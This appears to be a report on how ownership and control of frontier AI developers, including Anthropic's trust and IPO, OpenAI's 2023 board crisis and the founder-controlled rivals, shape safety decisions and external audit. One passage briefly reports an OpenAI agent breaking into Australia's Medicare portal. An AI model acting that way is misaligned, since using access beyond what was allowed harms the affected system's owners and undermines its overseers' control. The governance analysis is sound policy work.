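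Existing trustees choose their successors, which keeps investors out but leaves nobody outside to correct a poor choice. The current four are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the group looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair, because the trustees could hire experts but would still have to decide when to believe them over Anthropic's own staff.

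The power of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no end date, but it isn't permanent. In 2024, AI Lab Watch complained in *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust on terms Anthropic had not disclosed. Fortune (2026) still reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate it. In early October, loops found that the charter did not let shareholders convert the trust's share into an ordinary one without the trust's consent. He inferred that any way to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

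Mowshowitz reads the October filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. If that reading is right, the share sale has moved most of the power to threaten the trust from outside investors to insiders. Those insiders may care more about safety than a pension fund does, but they also have money at stake. At the offer price of $83 a share, each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion.

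### The board that fired Sam Altman

OpenAI tried to keep investors out of its boardroom. It began in 2015 as a non-profit, and in 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money but capped their profits and left the non-profit's board in control. The directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission, which is to make sure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, and most of them held no equity. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no board seat.

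On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it (Stokel-Walker, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, 2026). The board gave the public no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public. Greg Brockman, whom the board had removed as its chair, resigned the same day.

Investors pressed for Altman's return. On 20 November Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow the two men unless the directors resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there would be jobs for everyone. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, also signed the letter, although as a director he had voted to fire Altman.

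The employees also had money at stake. They held units that entitled them to a share of OpenAI's profits, and investors were preparing to buy some of these units at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. Many employees no doubt signed out of loyalty, or because the board would not explain itself, so it is impossible to know how many would have stayed if they had no units to sell.

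OpenAI agreed to take Altman back four days after dismissing him. Of the four directors who had voted to fire him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024.

The directors had the legal right to fire Altman, and no court or shareholder vote overturned their decision. But the staff could leave, and Microsoft had the money, computers and licence to OpenAI's technology that would have let them continue their work elsewhere. If the directors had stood by their decision, they might have kept control of the company but lost almost all its staff.

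The chief executive's dismissal was an imperfect test of whether such a board can enforce safety, because an independent review later concluded that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to it. Directors with clear evidence that a model was dangerous might have kept more of the staff's support. Employees may also accept a delayed model more readily than the loss of their chief executive, so halting a release may be safer for a board than firing the person who wants it.

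### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the equity, slightly less than Microsoft's share of about 27%. But it still controls the corporation, because it alone can appoint and remove the directors.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have gone to court to block the conversion, because they are responsible for seeing that charities use their assets properly. They agreed not to object if OpenAI accepted several conditions:

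- On questions of safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' returns.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures. It can also halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, had to be people who did not sit on the corporation's board.
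- OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Stokel-Walker reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, joined that board in September 2026 and attends the corporation's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Kolter and Christiano would together satisfy the third condition about a month before the deadline.

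Most of the other foundation directors also sit on the corporation's board, so they oversee a business they help to run. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the agreement is stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mainly giving out grants. But she says directors who sit on both boards could be "dazzled by the potential for profits".

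The committee also has to choose to step in. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a group of employees advises on whether a model is safe enough, and Altman or someone he designates decides. OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra is not evidence of whether the committee would overrule him, because public accounts attribute it to the company's own researchers and safety staff.

On paper, OpenAI's arrangement gives a safety body more direct power over a release than Anthropic's does. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus that release decisions go to the board. OpenAI also made its promises to public officials who can enforce them. Anthropic was never a charity, so it did not need those officials' consent. Anthropic's advantage is that none of its trustees sits on the company's board.

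The agreement with the attorneys general could still change. A critic quoted by Fortune in June said he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask to modify it if the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. The attorneys general could refuse, but they would face pressure from a company that employs thousands of people in California.

### Google, Meta and SpaceX

The other large American developers rely much less on special safety structures. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, merged with xAI in February 2026 and raised $75 billion when it went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The table's figures for Google and Meta are from 2025, and those for SpaceX are from before the merger.

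| Developer | Controlling holder | Share of votes | Share of equity | Body that can overrule management on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (owned by Alphabet) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Just over half | Just over a tenth | Only the board, which the founders' votes elect |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% | About 13% | Only the board; its separate Oversight Board rules on social media content |
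| SpaceX and xAI | Elon Musk | About 79% | About 42% | Only the board, as far as the public knows |

Page and Brin together hold only slightly more than half of the votes, so they could lose their joint majority by giving away or selling shares. They also have to agree with each other to use it. Zuckerberg and Musk each control the votes at their companies without needing anyone's agreement. Both also run their companies, so a director who tried to stop either of them would be opposing the person who could end that director's time on the board.

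DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, spent years asking for a legal structure that would give it more independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Google, Meta and SpaceX have each promised, under the September accord with the White House, to set up an independent board committee. The committee members might well be independent of executives below the chief executive, but at each of Meta and SpaceX, a single shareholder's votes will decide whether they keep their seats.

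### The suppliers that rivals share

All of these companies except Google depend heavily on others for computing power, and a few suppliers serve several rivals. Many of these suppliers also own shares in their customers.

| Company | Ties to Anthropic | Ties to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Shareholder; rents it computers | Shareholder; rents it computers |
| Amazon | Shareholder; rents it computers | Investor; rents it computers |
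| Google | Shareholder; supplies chips and rents it computers | Rents it computers |
| Nvidia | Shareholder; supplies chips | Investor; supplies chips |
| AMD | Shareholder; supplies chips | Supplies chips and gave it the right to buy AMD shares |
| Broadcom | Shareholder; supplies equipment and offers financing | Designs chips with it |

The ties extend to Musk's company. Google has owned part of SpaceX since 2015, and Nvidia has invested in xAI and sold it chips. Further up the supply chain, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, whichever company designs them.

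Several suppliers bought more of Anthropic when it went public. Zinner reports that Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and a TSMC company paid $26 billion for non-voting shares in a private sale alongside the public one. Some of this was money they had already promised. Google, for example, paid about $10 billion, but this reduced the financing that Anthropic could later request from Google from $20 billion to $10 billion. AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of shares as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips, and it paid half of that early.

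Contracts give these companies some of the influence that their shares do not. The contracts set the conditions on which Anthropic can draw financing, the delivery milestones that unlock payments and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Anthropic has commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and $70.7 billion of that is due in the year after September 2026. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) reports that its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate. A supplier that withheld chips or financing could probably hurt Anthropic faster than any shareholder could by voting.

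Suppliers depend on these orders too, because they have built factories and data centres to fill them. Zinner cautions that the contractual rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. A large investment does not guarantee loyalty either. Amazon was already one of Anthropic's biggest backers in June, when Amazon researchers wrote the report on Fable that came to the government's attention shortly before the export controls.

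## How concentrated ownership affects self-governance and audit

Amazon and Nvidia could hurt Anthropic by withholding chips or money, but neither they nor anyone who bought its shares in November can vote out its founders. Control that outside investors cannot vote out affects how closely a developer follows its own safety rules and what happens when an auditor finds that it has broken them.

### A founder's share of the cost

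A company with many small shareholders is vulnerable to takeovers, while a founder with a majority of the votes can decline to sell. Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, uses Twitter as an example in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). Elon Musk's 2022 bid was so far above its advisers' valuation that the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered other people's interests too.

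The same freedom extends to safety. Suppose a founder owns 2% of Tarn and controls most of its votes, and that delaying the new model would cost Tarn $10 billion. The founder bears $200 million of that. The other shareholders bear $9.8 billion and cannot prevent the delay. Let e be the founder's fraction of the equity, C the cost to the company, and B the most the founder would personally pay for the delay, whether out of conscience, pride or fear of a catastrophe. The founder will delay if

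B > e × C.

If a delay costs Tarn $10 billion, a founder with a 2% stake loses $200 million and would need to value the delay at more than that to choose it. A sole owner would need to value it at more than $10 billion. If Tarn is worth $1 trillion, the founder's stake is worth $20 billion, and the delay costs the founder 1% of it.

The same arithmetic applies to a reckless founder. Suppose releasing the model early would cost Tarn $10 billion in lawsuits and lost customers, but would make the founder the first person to build a superintelligence. A board that answered to ordinary shareholders would hold the model back to protect their money. The founder will release it if being first is worth more than $200 million to him or her. Voting control therefore gives more weight to the founder's preferences, whether they favour caution or haste. Neither calculation includes harm to the public unless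 the founder cares about it.

Legal scholars usually treat this as a defect. Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis argued in 2000 that a controlling owner's temptation to make choices that reduce the company's value grows faster and faster as the owner's stake shrinks. They were thinking of owners who expand the company for their own benefit or refuse good offers for it. A delay for safety also reduces the company's value, at least in the short run, but the public may welcome it.

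Developers' behaviour so far suggests that founder control does not reliably make a developer either careful or careless, though the sample is tiny. Meta and xAI, each controlled by a single founder, rejected all or part of the European Union's code of practice. Google, whose founders also control the company's votes, signed the whole code.

### Dissent, cash and share prices

A controlling owner can remove people who object. OpenAI directors who had fired the chief executive lost their seats in 2023 because the staff and Microsoft sided with him. A founder with a majority of the votes could have removed them without that help. The owner may rarely have to use this power, since a director who expects to lose a seat for objecting may not object.

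Stock exchanges also require less of such companies. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. Nasdaq doesn't require controlled companies to have a majority of independent directors or independent committees for pay and nominations, but the committee that oversees the financial audit must still be independent. Anthropic's trust partly makes up for this by choosing directors.

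Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that a board specify in advance who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it and who can override it, and require anyone who overrides it to record the reasons before the release. A founder could still override the pause, but an auditor could then check for the record, and its absence would be a clear breach.

Voting control does not remove the need to pay for chips, however. Sharma, who works on international AI standards, also wants boards to ask what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the year after September 2026, or roughly $17 billion every 90 days. In October, Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand. In November, the company's share sale and the private sale alongside it raised a total of $119.5 billion, according to *Anthropic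 shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic could therefore pay those bills for 90 days with no revenue, and it could keep selling its existing models while a new one was delayed.

The pressure comes from what Anthropic must pay in later years. Its commitments total roughly $900 billion, and Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) report in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that the filing revealed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. The company will have to pay for most of this with future revenue or money it has yet to raise. Investors will supply that money more readily if they expect fast growth. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as having told them that its core plan was to use AI to build better AI and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. A founder who slowed this work would give up part of the plan that investors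 had paid for.

A smaller developer is much less able to resist investors' demands. If Tarn had six months of cash left, its next investor could insist on a launch date, and the founder's votes would not help because the investor could refuse to invest. An auditor should therefore ask how long the developer could survive without new money, as well as who has authority to stop a release.

Employees have money at stake too. At the offer price, Anthropic's 5,300 employees held about $232 billion in shares, or $44 million each on average, as Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*. Holdings varied widely, and at least 400 early hires had $100 million or more. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first trading day, and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. For an average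 holding, that 35% would be about $15 million of shares.

Employee share ownership matters because employees run the tests and answer the auditor's questions. For instance, the 16 staff whose survey answers Anthropic relied on in February presumably owned shares. Few people would knowingly hide a serious danger for money, but many safety results are ambiguous, and it is easier to believe that an ambiguous result is fine if the alternative might cost you several million dollars.

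Wealth can also make employees braver. A researcher who has sold $4 million of shares can afford to resign, and one who plans to give the money away may not mind losing some of it. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September over safety, spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day the company listed. But people who leave lose access to the evidence, so their warnings soon go out of date.

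*Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic tries to hire people who care about more than money, and asks candidates what they would do if the stock fell to zero. Candidates can easily guess which answer the company wants. A better protection would be to pay risk assessors in cash instead of stock, or to make them wait several months after a release decision before selling their shares.

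Finally, rich owners can influence the rules that auditors apply. Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 American election, mostly to help Trump. In early 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safety rules, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund a group that prefers lighter regulation. Shareholders sometimes vote against a company's political spending, but they cannot outvote a founder who holds a majority, and they have no say over the founder's personal spending. An owner who runs the company carefully may still lobby for a law that lets developers choose their own auditors.

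### When investors bought hospitals

The best evidence on how owners affect professional work comes from American health care. Private equity firms buy whole companies with investors' money and, usually, a lot of borrowed money, hoping to sell them at a profit within several years. They have bought many hospitals and nursing homes, so researchers can compare care before and after the purchases.

Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023) compared 51 hospitals that private equity firms had bought with 259 similar hospitals they had not bought. The researchers used records of about 4.8 million hospital stays between 2009 and 2019 by patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. They counted injuries and infections that patients acquired in hospital and that good care can often prevent. The rate at the purchased hospitals rose by 25.4% relative to the others, or about 4.6 extra cases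 per 10,000 stays (also cited in the review *Corporate Profits and the Health of Americans*). Falls rose by 27%. Bloodstream infections from central lines, which are tubes placed in a large vein, rose by 38% even though the hospitals inserted fewer lines.

Although injuries and infections increased, fewer patients died in the purchased hospitals. But these hospitals were treating somewhat younger patients and transferring more of them elsewhere, and the difference in deaths had disappeared by 30 days after discharge. Investors do not pick hospitals at random, so the purchases may not have caused all of the increase in injuries and infections.

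*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, by Gupta, Howell and colleagues, deals more directly with the possibility that nursing homes with different owners attract different kinds of patients. People tend to choose a home nearby, and whether the closest one belongs to a private equity firm is largely a matter of luck, so the study used distance to separate the effect of the owner from the kind of patient the home attracted. It estimated that going to a home owned by private equity raised a patient's risk of death by 11%, though this applies only to patients whose choice depended on distance. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also declined under private equity ownership.

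The profit motive alone does not explain this. Tradeoffs (2021), a health policy news organisation, reports that so many American nursing homes were already run for profit that the researchers could compare private equity with other for-profit owners. They could also separate the effect of belonging to a chain. NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes* (2021) summarises an earlier draft of the study, which linked private equity purchases to higher management fees and fewer caregivers.

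Other results are milder. Dixit, Philips and colleagues (2026), in *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations*, found no meaningful change in hospital admissions after private equity firms bought primary care practices, and a modest fall in emergency visits. Turning patients away may also be part of the harm. Jiao (2025), in *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health*, studied 66 purchased hospitals and 290 similar ones, and found a 12% fall in the purchased hospitals' share of births covered by Medicaid, the public scheme for people on low incomes.

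These findings apply only partly to AI. A private equity firm usually owns most of what it controls, so it keeps most of the savings from cutting staff, and it plans to sell before any damage to the hospital's reputation costs it much. Anthropic's founders have small stakes and no obvious plan to leave. The evidence is more relevant to a developer with heavy debts and an investor who wants to sell soon, and it has very little bearing on a founder who does not need the money.

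Almost any owner seems able to damage professional work without overruling anyone's judgement, simply by employing fewer people to do it. Doctors and nurses kept their licences and their legal duties to patients after the sales, yet some of the care got worse. Tarn's founder could respect a licensed safety officer's veto in every case and still halve the team that runs the tests. The officer would then see fewer bad results and less often refuse to sign. An auditor should therefore check budgets and staffing as well as who signed what.

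### Keeping investors out of the profession

Some professions try to avoid this problem by restricting who may own them. Nearly every American state follows an American Bar Association rule that bars lawyers from sharing a law firm's ownership or fees with non-lawyers. Many states also forbid ordinary corporations to practise medicine or control doctors' clinical decisions. The reasoning is that a lawyer may have to recommend a settlement that earns the firm less, and a doctor may have to advise against a profitable operation. Outside owners have no professional duty to the client or patient, and no licence to lose if they push for the more profitable choice.

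Investors have found ways around both bans. In medicine, a cooperative doctor owns the practice on paper, while an investor-owned management company supplies the building, the equipment and most of the staff for a large fee. Its contract may let it transfer the doctor's shares to someone else if the doctor stops cooperating. Oregon restricted such arrangements in medicine in 2025. Law firms have started to use similar management companies, and Arizona has allowed people who are not lawyers to own law firms since 2021.

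Dixit and colleagues' result comes from primary care practices, the kind of business that the medical bans cover. Leaving clinical decisions with doctors may have protected patients after the purchases, even where investors controlled the rest of the business. But the researchers did not compare states with strict and weak bans, so this is only a guess.

A frontier developer could not raise enough money under a ban on outside ownership like the one for law firms. A law firm mostly needs money for offices and salaries, which partners can finance themselves. If Anthropic's 5,300 employees had supplied the $81 billion it raised from the public, each would have had to contribute about $15 million. Borrowing would not solve the problem, because lenders would want conditions of their own.

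A ban on voting by outside investors would be more practical, since they could still supply the money. Anthropic already has this arrangement with Amazon and Google. But suppliers can still get influence through their contracts, much as a management company does through its contract with a doctor. Such a ban would also give control to employees with very large shareholdings. Like partners in a law firm, they would profit from the company's work, but they have no professional licence that a court could take away.

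Protecting particular decisions would probably be better than restricting ownership of the whole company. A law could let anyone invest in Tarn but forbid investors and executives to overrule the safety officer, and it could set a minimum budget for testing. This would not limit how much money Tarn could raise. A regulator would still have to check that the budget paid for real tests.

### When rivals have the same investors

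Investors can also affect safety by owning shares in several competitors. In the race between Tarn and its rival, Tarn gained $30 million by cutting its tests and cost the rival $50 million. An investor with equal stakes in both would want Tarn to test fully, because the two companies together lose $20 million if it doesn't. Suppose Tarn's managers value each dollar of the rival's profit at w dollars of their own. They will test fully if

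50w > 30,

that is, if w is above 0.6. Shared ownership could therefore slow a race without any agreement between the companies.

Economists disagree about whether this happens in practice. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu studied American airlines, many of which are partly owned by the same large investment funds. They estimated that tickets on an average route cost 3–7% more than they would if no investor owned shares in competing airlines. Tecu (2021), in *“Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership” at Seven Years*, describes the work as potentially the first evidence that this very common pattern of ownership raises prices.

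Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone, in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects in the Airline Industry*, objected that the measure of shared ownership also includes each airline's market share. They argued that market shares, rather than the investors, explained the link with prices, and supported this with a test meant to hold market shares constant. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, in *A Refutation of "Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects in the Airline Industry"*, replied that the test failed to do this, because its substitute measure was strongly correlated with market shares. The effect of shared ownership on prices remains plausible but unsettled. It is also unclear how a fund that owns a few percent of an airline would get the airline's managers to compete less.

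The effect would probably be weak in AI even if it is real for airlines. It depends on shared investors being able to influence managers, and founders can outvote them at Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX. Many shared investors are also suppliers. Nvidia sells chips to competing developers, so a joint slowdown might raise the value of its shares in developers but reduce its own sales.

A large investment fund may own part of competing AI developers, and also of the hospitals, banks and insurers that a catastrophe would damage. That gives it a financial reason to want better safeguards. But its other companies also buy AI, so the fund would want cheap, capable models quickly, and it may not be able to tell which delays are worthwhile. If shared ownership softens competition, it could even reduce safety where developers compete partly on their reputation for safety, as Amodei hopes they will.

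### What a stock-market listing adds

Anthropic (2026) offered 980 million shares to the public, so it now has to comply with securities law as well as satisfy its founders, and outsiders will learn more about it. Gadinis told Ortutay that the incentive to be open with investors could be as powerful as the mechanisms in Anthropic's own structure. There is already some evidence of this, since the company disclosed in its share prospectus in November that it had met its threshold for automated research.

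| What a listing adds | What it checks | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Audited accounts | Whether the company reports its revenue, costs and assets fairly | Whether its models are dangerous |
| Disclosure duties | Whether investors learn facts that matter to them | Harm to other people that would barely affect the company's value |
| Shareholder suits | Whether the company misled investors | Compensation for anyone else |

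An accounting firm would want to know about a nine-hour bypass at Tarn only if it might change the accounts, for instance because customers were likely to sue. The accountants would not repeat the test or judge whether nine hours was good enough. The Securities and Exchange Commission does not vouch for what a company discloses either. Anthropic had to state on its prospectus that the commission had not judged whether the document was accurate or adequate.

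Disclosure duties depend on what is "material", which roughly means important to a reasonable investor. An incident can be very important to the public without being material. When an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, the direct effects were minor. A listed company worth $1 trillion could reasonably have concluded that the breach would not matter to its shareholders, although the Australian government obviously wanted to know.

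The threat of lawsuits also encourages companies to list every danger they can think of. Anthropic's filing contains more than 90 pages of risks, including existential risks to humanity, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Such warnings help protect the company because investors will find it harder to claim they weren't warned. They are less useful to someone who wants to know which risks have grown since last year. Lawsuits may also make a company more careful about promising specific safeguards, since shareholders could sue over a broken promise.

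Shareholders of Anthropic have little chance of enforcing its safety mission directly. Sharma explains that outside investors can enforce the terms of its Long-Term Benefit Trust only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year, and they must keep at least that much until the case ends. At the offer price, that stake would be worth roughly $100 billion. Few investors have that much to tie up in one company, and those who do may not want to use it to defend a limit on profits.

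Under securities law, a listed American company that changes its accounting firm must tell the public within four business days and disclose any recent serious disagreements with the old firm. No general rule of this kind covers safety auditors, and the securities rule would be worth copying. If Tarn dropped its auditor over the nine-hour bypass, outsiders might only notice a different name on the next report.

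### Whether restraint lasts

Anthropic's recent conduct is the best argument for letting founders keep control. According to Amodei, the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead to stay true to its mission. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company announced the six-week training delay eleven days after its shares began trading, and that it may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. A chief executive without voting control might have worried that investors would demand a more aggressive replacement. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. If that happened, nearly all its shareholders would object, and only someone they could not dismiss could ignore them.

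Founder control has not yet faced much pressure, though. Anthropic's shares rose after the announcement, so there was little shareholder opposition to overcome. OpenAI, which had no controlling founder, withdrew a model and paused training in the same year, so restraint does not require one. The law did not require Anthropic to delay, so the same people could decide differently next time.

One reason for external audit is that if a handful of people can decide how much risk everyone else should bear, others need to know what those few know. In *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026), the law professor Ann Lipton says of Anthropic's founders and trustees that people either trust them to balance society's interests properly or they don't. Most of the people who might check a founder from inside the company depend on the founder for their jobs, or own shares that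 would lose value if they raised the alarm. An external auditor can at least give evidence to someone who has neither of these ties.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that good intentions are enough. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's own company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. In a summary of the argument, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf adds that Amodei was very concerned about the dangers, but not enough to delay the sale. This criticism is a little unfair, because the sale also paid for safety work and a delay would not have made any model safer. But even a sincere founder with billions of dollars at stake is badly placed to judge whether the company is moving too fast.

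Karpf also identifies the main weakness of relying on audits. Amodei had compared METR's work inside Anthropic to bank supervision, and Karpf replies that bank supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties. A report that goes only to a board the founder controls is little stronger than an internal audit. Unless a regulator with the power to act also received the report, it would not restrain a founder who already knew and accepted the risk.

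A careful founder has good reasons to want such an audit anyway. Without one, outsiders cannot easily tell a careful founder from a careless one. Founders also die, retire and change their minds, and their voting shares may last longer than their good intentions. Tarn's founder could address both problems by letting an outside body choose the auditor, sending that body every full report, and requiring its consent for any change to the arrangement. The founder would still control the company's products and strategy, and would give up only the power to replace an auditor for reporting bad news.
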